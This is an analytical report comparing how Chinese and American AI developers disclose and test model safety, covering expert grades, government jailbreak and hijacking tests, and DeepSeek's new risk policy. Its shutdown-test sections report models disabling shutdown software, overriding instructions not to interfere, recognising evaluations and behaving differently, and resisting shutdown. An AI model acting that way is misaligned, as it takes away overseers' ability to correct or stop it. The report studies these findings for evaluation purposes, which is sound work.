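Z.ai's entry for cyberattacks is a borderline case because the company published a measurement of a potentially dangerous capability, but presented it as a sign of the model's quality. It reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess Claude's cyber risk. Z.ai didn't say what score would worry it or what it would do then. Some of the information that critics want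 from Chinese developers may therefore already be in their benchmark tables, although readers have to assess the danger themselves.

The best American disclosures have large gaps too. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm, on its flagship model. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Mistral, which launches its models in France without any Chinese filing, published as little as DeepSeek.

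American companies' disclosure is also becoming a form of compliance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published such results before any state required it, so the practice didn't begin because of these laws. But from now on, differences between American and Chinese safety reports will partly reflect what each government requires.

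Chinese rules have mostly directed companies' disclosures to officials. The institute summarises a draft Shanghai standard for testing multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The draft lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among potentially dangerous capabilities, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. Evaluators would have to write a detailed report with figures and case studies. The report would also be useful to the public if the developer or the authorities released it.

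### How reviewers graded the companies

For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas. In the previous edition (2025), which used evidence collected up to 8 November, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D overall and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. By July 2026, DeepSeek had fallen to an F and Z.ai to a D-minus, while Alibaba Cloud's grade did not change. The table shows the July grades for the three Chinese companies and four others.

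| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | F | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- | D- | D- | F | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ | D | D | D- | D |

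Current harms was the best or joint-best area for all three Chinese companies, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher there than both Meta and xAI. That area includes safety benchmarks, privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content and the companies' record of incidents. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks on them. This is roughly what we would expect if the companies worked mainly on what Chinese rules require, since those rules cover harmful answers and labelling but not dangerous capabilities.

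However, limited disclosure could also explain the pattern. Outsiders can run a safety benchmark on any public model without its developer's cooperation, so a secretive company can still get a decent grade for current harms. Reviewers depend much more on what the company discloses when they grade risk assessment, so a developer that tested thoroughly but published nothing would show the same split. The institute tried to reduce this problem with a questionnaire, but Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to return it.

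Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the December edition commended practices that Beijing requires. The institute said mandatory content labels and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards on risk management, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. In July, however, it said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and it urged them to stop deferring to regulators and do their own safety research.

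Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the grades are for. A label on a fake video protects viewers equally well whether the company added it to comply with a law or because its executives thought it was right. Motive matters more for risks that no rule covers yet, because a company that acts only when rules require it will do nothing about them.

The reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, and with properly addressing an incident in which an agent acted without permission. These topics are closer to loss of control than to anything in the 31 regulated content categories, so at least some Chinese disclosure covers frontier risks.

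The December and July editions of the index state that Z.ai had not published a safety framework, despite the institute's own entry of November 2025. Both editions agree with METR's list.

### What DeepSeek reported about R1

DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains one of the fuller safety disclosures from a Chinese company. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 without safety results, but the version of the paper that *Nature* published that September, after peer review, included a substantial safety section. DeepSeek ran the model on six public tests and on its own question bank.

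| Test | What it covers | Regulated content or frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social stereotypes, for example about age, gender or ethnicity | Regulated content |
| Simple Safety Tests | Suicide, violence, illegal goods, fraud and child abuse | Regulated content |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | A wide mix of attempts to provoke harmful answers | Mostly regulated content |
| Do-Not-Answer | Requests a model should refuse, from discrimination to privacy | Mostly regulated content |
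| XSTest | Harmless questions that sound dangerous, alongside dangerous ones | Neither; it mainly measures excessive refusal |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and copyright | Both |
| DeepSeek's own bank | 1,120 questions on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics | Mostly regulated content |

DeepSeek also tested R1 with questions in 50 languages and with questions reworded as jailbreaks. These tests changed how the questions were asked and did not cover more kinds of harm, but they went beyond the plain questions that the filing relies on.

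The list overlaps heavily with the regulated content categories, but DeepSeek did not simply translate its filing. None of the four headings in its own test bank is political, although political content is the first concern of the Chinese standard. DeepSeek seems to have chosen tests that foreign researchers would recognise. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies test only what the CAC asks for, though it doesn't show much interest in frontier risks.

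HarmBench is the only one of the six public tests with a substantial share of questions on weapons and hacking, and even there DeepSeek measured whether R1 gave harmful answers. DeepSeek reported no test of whether a novice could do more with R1's help than without it, whether R1 could break into a network, or whether it would try to evade its operators. DeepSeek warns in the paper that R1's stronger reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable, but it reported no measurement of that capability.

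Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, published by the China Media Project, notes that DeepSeek's own figures put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek responded with a "risk control system" that screens conversations on its own service. The China Media Project then tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, and still got accurate instructions for making anthrax and cyanide.

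DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing numbers that made it look bad. An outsider could compare them with other companies' results and test the claimed remedy, which is the main benefit of disclosure.

### The notice on training methods

In the same month, DeepSeek published a notice for users on how its models work and how it trains them. According to Arab48's summary, the company says it uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to deal with some problems in its data. It also admits that its models may produce false information and that it cannot guarantee to prevent this. The notice contains no test result for a named model, so it would not count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's rule.

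Regulation probably prompted DeepSeek's notice. China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, and DeepSeek issued the notice along with an announcement about its new labels. Under the official standard for filings, providers should also inform users of a service's limitations and give them a summary of its models and algorithms, which is roughly what the notice does. This inference is based on the notice's timing and content, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons, such as reassuring users abroad.

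No Chinese rule required the R1 paper's safety section. DeepSeek added material on safety in response to peer reviewers' comments. The section has figures that other people can check, while DeepSeek's other document, which a rule probably prompted, describes procedures in general terms. Two documents from one company can't establish a general pattern, but the difference makes sense because a company can meet a requirement to inform users with a page of plain description, while a reviewer who doubts a claim will ask for the data.

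### What silence can show

The 813 releases without a disclosure are closer to nine separate pieces of evidence that Chinese companies don't test than to 813. If a company's lawyers or managers have decided not to publish safety results, none of its releases will include them, even for models it tested carefully. The hundredth release without results from the same company adds almost nothing to what the first ten showed. The large number does establish that non-disclosure is the normal practice rather than an occasional oversight.

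DeepSeek's R1 paper reports safety tests, compares the company with competitors and discloses an embarrassing weakness, but it describes no tests of biological, cyber or autonomous capabilities. Because DeepSeek was willing to publish this much, the omission makes it more likely that the company had not run such tests for R1. DeepSeek might instead have considered the results too dangerous to release, though American companies usually report their conclusions without revealing hazardous details.

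DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and could have started more testing since then, so the gaps in R1's safety section are weak evidence of what the company does now. SemiAnalysis's count ends on 15 September 2026, so it misses changes that several companies made to their disclosures soon afterwards.

When a developer releases open weights without publishing safety test results, a hospital, a bank or a foreign government that wants to use the model has to test it or take the developer's word. Other researchers can't check whether the tests were hard enough, and nobody can hold the company to a threshold it never announced. These problems are the same whether the developer ran no tests or ran excellent ones and didn't publish the results.

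## How Chinese models behave in outside tests

Outside tests can check what the critics' claim predicts without relying on what companies choose to publish. If Chinese developers train mainly for what the rules require, their models should be tightly controlled on regulated content and weakly guarded on frontier risks. The filing's reliance on plain questions also suggests that a model trained to pass it will refuse open requests for something harmful but often comply when the request is disguised or part of a longer task.

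### Political and dangerous requests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

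These results are roughly what the critics would predict, but the two figures measure different things. The political test measured how the models answered 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, while the 94 percent is the rate at which an attack on a model succeeded. The same attack might get past DeepSeek's political controls just as easily, in which case its models would be weakly guarded on everything and the rules would explain little of these results. The narratives could also come from the training data, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese state media may repeat it even without safety training.

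CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the tests didn't include any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The leading American models come with their developers' filters, which may have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. But gpt-oss is open-weight too, which suggests that openness alone doesn't explain such a wide gap.

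CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much a model's political answers can depend on language. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Alex Colville found Moonshot's models more open than DeepSeek's on sensitive subjects, which the language difference may explain if he tested them partly in English.

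The difference between languages could come from Moonshot training the model to pass the filing, which covers services for the public in mainland China. It could also have arisen without any effort by Moonshot, if the model learned different views from Chinese and English text. The measure may miss some political control, because a model that declines to answer may not repeat any talking points, and refusal is one of the things the filing tests.

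CAISI's later publications covered only part of the comparison. The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation reported no test of dangerous requests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and the results it published in May covered only capability and cost. Its July assessments of models from Z.ai and Moonshot included dangerous requests but no political ones.

CAISI also has a political role. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as clear evidence that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's instructions include looking for malign foreign influence. This is a reason to examine its choice of tests closely, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Politics can also delay publication. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government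 for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers frontier risks more fully. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a customer who downloaded the model might. It tested the American models with their public safeguards, including any specialised filters their developers had added.

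This set-up fairly compares what a would-be attacker faces, because anyone can run GLM-5.2 without a filter and nobody outside Anthropic can do that with the public version of Claude. It compares how well the companies trained their models to refuse less fairly, because part of the American advantage may come from the filters. CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have filters too.

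CAISI asked each model a private set of sensitive biology questions and measured how often the model complied and how much of the relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied much more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how much they would help someone trying to make a weapon.

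The cyber results were more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, in biology as well as cyber. So GLM-5.2 does not fit the prediction that a model trained for the filing will refuse plain requests and answer disguised ones, at least for public jailbreaks.

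CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing a working attack on a known flaw in browser software, over as many as 300 messages. The model refused none of them. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that usually refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6 percent chance of refusing none. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

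SaferAI, a safety non-profit, similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. This appears to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten browser tasks, included no stated criminal purpose. "Dual-use" work has legitimate uses, and a security researcher may need to build an attack to show that a flaw is serious.

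If that explanation is right, GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on whether a request sounds malicious than on how dangerous the work is. A developer could produce this behaviour by training a model on lists of bad questions, which the filing encourages, or by copying the refusal training that became common in the West before China had a filing procedure.

The assessment also contains some evidence that supports the companies' defenders. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, hoping an AI agent will obey them. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also resisted CAISI's own automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such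 instructions.

Z.ai reported no results for agent security or safeguards when it launched GLM-5.2. In outside tests, the model did better on agent security than readers might have expected from that omission, which suggests that Z.ai had not neglected it. However, resistance to hijacking also matters to paying customers, because a hijacked assistant could send their passwords to strangers. Biology safeguards have less commercial value, and GLM-5.2 did clearly worse on them than its American competitors.

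### Same rules, different models

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the prediction about disguised requests much better. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but complied with 98 to 100 percent of requests when the prompts were manipulative.

The perfect score on direct requests is some evidence against the view that Chinese companies train only for regulated content. None of the 31 categories mentions CBRN weapons, although the one on terrorism could cover some of the requests. DeepSeek must have trained the model on such requests, or on data that taught it to refuse them. But its effort does not seem to have gone much beyond getting the model to refuse direct requests.

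Other Chinese companies have done better than DeepSeek against at least one well-known jailbreak. The Singapore lab Neo Research tried a three-year-old public jailbreak on several models, and The Next Web reports that it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Resisting such an old jailbreak shows only minimal robustness. But all three companies' public chatbots have to go through the same filing procedure, so the procedure can't explain the different results. The companies' own priorities, skills and budgets must account for some of the difference.

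### Concordia's risk monitor

Most outside tests cover one or two models at one point in time. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, using the same benchmarks for all of them. It scores each model on capability and safety, and uses a risk index to track cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

*10 key insights* summarises the first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. Concordia found that the highest risk index in each area had risen over the previous year, by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. The table shows the models' scores on the safety benchmarks.

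| Benchmark | What it tests | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% refused more than 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
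| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology benchmarks produced quite different results for the same industry, with 40 percent of models refusing most harmful questions on one and only 15 percent on the other. A Chinese model's refusal rate on one benchmark therefore means little unless other models have answered the same questions.

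Concordia's results by model family are more useful for judging the companies:

- OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas, and were the only families that always scored above 80 against jailbreaks.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier in cyber offence, biology and chemistry early in the year, and then less risky.
- Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology.
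- xAI's Grok models became much riskier on loss of control.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ from all the other companies at least as noticeably as American companies differ from Chinese ones. Labenz said much the same about safeguards after his visit to China. The fall in risk at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax is also hard to attribute to the filing, which doesn't require tests on biological or chemical weapons. But the companies may not have meant to reduce those risks in particular, since general training against harmful answers might also have lowered the index.

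On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced first-quarter results under a headline stating that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. This result covers the whole group of developers, so it reflects the difficulty of the two problems more than anything specific to China. Developers have used refusal training for years and can measure its effect with a list of questions, but they have no equally mature method for making an agent accept correction.

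Concordia released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported on 12 August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even while safeguards improve, if the models' capabilities grow faster. The new version may also measure risk differently, so part of the increase may not reflect changes in the models.

Loss of control is the hardest of the four areas to measure. The first report used MASK, the honesty benchmark, as an early warning, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is a reasonable choice, but a model could be honest in conversation and still ignore an instruction to stop. Concordia also works closely with some of the people whose models it scores, and wrote an open-weight risk framework with Z.ai staff. These ties could bias its scores, although others can check at least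 some of its findings using the public benchmarks.

### Shutdown tests

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested loss of control more directly when it evaluated DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The Straits Times reports that in the week after its release on 17 October, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations to see whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

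When Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

The fall from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no strong tendency to protect itself. Fangcun's researchers similarly write that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". A developer could address much of this by adding a standing instruction. But 2 percent is still too high for a shutdown control. If each shutdown had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 50 shutdowns would be about 64 percent.

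Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail, access to dangerous tools and explicit permission for shutdown. The filing doesn't test any of this behaviour, so there would be little reason to expect the improvement if DeepSeek trained almost entirely for the filing. However, it could be a side effect of making the model better at following instructions. Testing ran from 4 to 25 October, starting before the model's release, presumably because Fangcun tested the older versions first.

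American models fail similar tests. TC260's third framework cites industry reports of models disabling the scripts meant to shut them down, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. Fangcun's 39 percent result is a good reason to worry about DeepSeek's model, but showing that DeepSeek is behind its American competitors would require running the same test on their models.

### Models that recognise a test

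Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Neo Research has tried to measure this problem across companies. It used a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional situation threatens a model's goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web, the score measures how often a model detected the test and changed its behaviour.

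Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent, Kimi K2.6 60 percent, GLM 5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent. A low score is not necessarily reassuring. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, because V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the fictional scenario but could not consistently act on that recognition. Chinese models' scores may therefore rise towards Claude's as the models improve.

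Good results are less trustworthy when a model recognizes that it is being tested, since it might behave well only during tests. The effect on bad results is less clear. A model that disables shutdown software in a test it recognizes might do the same or worse in real use, or it might do so only because the scenario is obviously fictional and nothing is at stake. Fangcun's 39 percent could therefore be too low or too high.

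The problem also affects China's filing process, which is based on the assumption that a chatbot will answer the public the same way it answers officials' test questions. A model that could tell an official's account from a customer's might pass without being any safer. Nobody has shown that a Chinese model does this in a filing, and the bank's simple questions may not prompt it to, but Neo Research's results make the assumption less certain.

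Test results can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. Anzen Research, which audited Moonshot's Kimi K3, found that the model recognised tests almost every time, including when it did nothing wrong. The model's scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations. Some refusals came from the hosting company's filter, so they were weak evidence of how Moonshot had trained the model.

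### When users remove the safeguards

Because users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. GLM-5.2's better refusals are still useful, because many people won't know how to change the model and will run it as released. The refusals give little protection against a skilled attacker, and the risk from one depends mainly on what the model can do.

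*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

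Kimi K3 was weaker at developing attacks on browser software. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. Its safeguards blocked none of this work. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities, so the assessment can't show whose safeguards were better.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the institutes published results showing that the model's safeguards allowed offensive hacking and that it sometimes completed a simulated network attack. Moonshot may have already known this from its own tests, or it may have learned it from the two governments. Either way, the release let anyone download a model with this capability and safeguards that did not block its use.

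## What companies changed in autumn 2026, and why

Between August and early December 2026, five Chinese developers announced safety measures that the filing does not require. Most of these announcements came too late for SemiAnalysis to count.

| Developer | When | Reported measure | Evidence in the press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | August | Security review before opening GLM-5.3's weights | Assurance only |
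| Moonshot | October | Less offensive cyber ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Assurance only |
| Tencent | Early November | Less offensive cyber ability in Hy4, and an outside risk assessment | Names of the assessors, no results |
| Alibaba | 16 November | Filtered training data, CBRN safety training and closed weights for Qwen4-Max | One general conclusion from internal tests |
| DeepSeek | 26 November | Outside assessment of V4 Pro | Report by the assessor |
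| DeepSeek | 3 December | Company-wide policy on systemic risk | 12-page summary |

The companies may have put figures in technical documents that reporters did not cover. But a customer who relied on news coverage would have seen test findings for only one of the five.

### Removing offensive skills

The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, a Bloomberg report from November, says Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai probably found those flaws with GLM-5.3, which would mean it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities on real software. The report doesn't give a score or the number of flaws, so outsiders can't tell how capable the model was.

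Moonshot and Tencent went further and reduced their models' offensive abilities, but the article doesn't say by how much. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July could check Moonshot's claim by running the same simulated network attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Tencent also had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, assess Hy4's risks before releasing the weights, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Alice is an Israeli-American start-up, and Fangcun AI had tested a DeepSeek model in October without DeepSeek's help. An assessment before release can still change the decision to release, so it is more useful than the late results that SemiAnalysis found for most of the models that had any.

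Alibaba's measures were the broadest of the four. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company sorted training data by the intent of each task, removing content on offensive cyberattacks and keeping material on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It added safety datasets and further training on CBRN risks, which are not named in any of the 31 regulated content categories. Alibaba also checked that the model writes secure code, but this mainly improves product quality, since it protects the customer's software and does little to stop the customer from attacking someone else's.

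Alibaba said its internal tests found no evidence of "significant high-risk capabilities", according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*. That statement might barely meet SemiAnalysis's rule, which accepts a substantive conclusion without a number. But the article doesn't say what Alibaba tested, what it would have considered significant, or whether it tested a version of the model without refusal training.

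Removing offensive material from an open-weight model's training data is harder to undo than refusal training. Users can train refusals away fairly easily, but teaching a model something it never learned takes suitable data and more work. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, told Bloomberg that the method strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is not perfect. His firm had just worked with Tencent on Hy4, so he is not a neutral judge.

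The method's weakness is that intent is a poor guide to danger in cybersecurity, where repairs and attacks both begin with finding a flaw. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten requests for browser attacks that came without a stated criminal purpose. Filtering training data by intent could leave a similar gap, because a model could still learn much of the skill from the defensive material.

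### DeepSeek's outside assessment

DeepSeek commissioned the only one of these evaluations whose findings the press reported in any detail. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia alone was responsible for the testing and conclusions, DeepSeek could not change or block the findings, and payment did not depend on them.

Concordia's evaluation of V4 Pro covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It found that the model had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers but resisted attempts to shut it down in some tests, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The August version was substantially safer than the April one. However, Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) stresses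 that the model's protections are fragile and that attackers could still misuse it, particularly for hacking.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek cares about more than what the CAC asks for. The filing includes no test of self-replication or resistance to shutdown, and a company interested only in its image would not normally pay for a report it couldn't edit. But the report appeared more than three months after the model it assessed, too late to influence that release. Concordia also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, as Báo Mới notes, and may want more work from the company.

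### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek's earlier notice on its training methods is a baseline for judging the policy. In it, DeepSeek listed privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse concerns, but did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. DeepSeek also said that it publicly released all its model weights.

The December policy changes both positions. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it allows DeepSeek to keep a model's weights closed. The policy's list of risks omits radiological and nuclear weapons but otherwise matches the standard frontier risks. ITHome reports that DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" to mean the same thing.

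The fullest account comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek assesses a model separately for each release channel, one being open weights and the other its website and API. The assessment works roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek tests what the model can do in each risk area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough.
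2. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the global frontier, and assigns it a level from L1 to L3 in each area.
3. For L2 and L3 it also does a red-line analysis, which asks how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome DeepSeek considers unacceptable.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and how uncertain those estimates are. It also records how much the model adds to existing risk, both by itself and cumulatively.

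Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) adds that L1 models still have to pass a safety assessment and that an internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights from L2 upwards. The conditions for releasing weights are therefore these:

| Level | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
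| L2 | At or above that model but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally, and committee approval |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, unlike filters on its own servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can instead pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

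The tests without guardrails may be less demanding than they sound. 程 and ITHome list them only under L2, while Yicai reports that DeepSeek tests every model intended for open release without the guardrails used on its own service. Yicai's version is stricter about which models DeepSeek tests, but it suggests that "guardrails" means external filters. The policy treats a model's internal safety training as a separate layer of protection. If the tests leave that training in place, they measure what people can get from the model as released, and may underestimate what an attacker could get after retraining it to stop refusing. In their framework, Z.ai and Concordia ask developers to assess the retrained version too.

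### Levels that depend on other companies' models

DeepSeek sets a model's level by comparing it with other models, so the level can change even if the model does not. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the frontier models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another company then releases the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the analysis.

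A dangerous model can therefore be in L1. If the reference model were Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI found could attack weakly defended networks, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would be in L1, even if it could attack many of the same networks. It would still have to pass DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment, but the policy would not require DeepSeek to check how close it came to a red line.

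The rule has a reasonable justification, similar to the one Tse and colleagues give for lighter measures on weaker models. Refusing to release a weak model when a stronger one is already freely available would deprive legitimate users of it and barely hinder attackers. An L1 release also cannot raise the maximum danger from open-weight models, since an L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest of them. If every developer followed the policy, only models that had gone through a red-line analysis could raise that maximum. But other developers don't have to follow it, and a single careless release lowers the requirements for all of DeepSeek's later models.

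A weaker model also isn't always less useful to an attacker. A slightly less capable model might be much cheaper to run or much easier to manipulate into answering dangerous requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with nearly all dangerous requests from Struppek and colleagues when the prompts were manipulative, so it could be more useful to an unskilled attacker than a stronger model with better safeguards. ITHome and Yicai describe L1 in terms of capability, but 程 describes it in terms of risk, which could take such differences into account. The distinction also matters for loss of control, where a model's tendencies are as important as its capabilities.

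A sample safety framework by METR (2025), written with European rules in mind, also uses this kind of comparison, in a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". But that heading refers to the other model's safety. If DeepSeek compares only capability, it may use a rival model as a benchmark without knowing whether anyone assessed that model's safety.

The stricter levels may not affect DeepSeek for a while. Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), an AI-written article reviewed by an editor. If that is right, V4 Pro would be in L1 in all five, despite resisting shutdown in some tests. CAISI estimated in April that the original V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. This estimate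 covers general capability, so it doesn't establish the model's level for hacking or biology, but it is some evidence that the level is low.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

DeepSeek apparently chooses the reference models and the tests, sets the red lines and judges how much margin is enough. An L3 model needs a margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally, but the published accounts mention no duty to show anyone else the record. Two careful teams with the same test results could disagree about whether the margin was adequate. 程 also sees measuring that margin as an unsolved problem.

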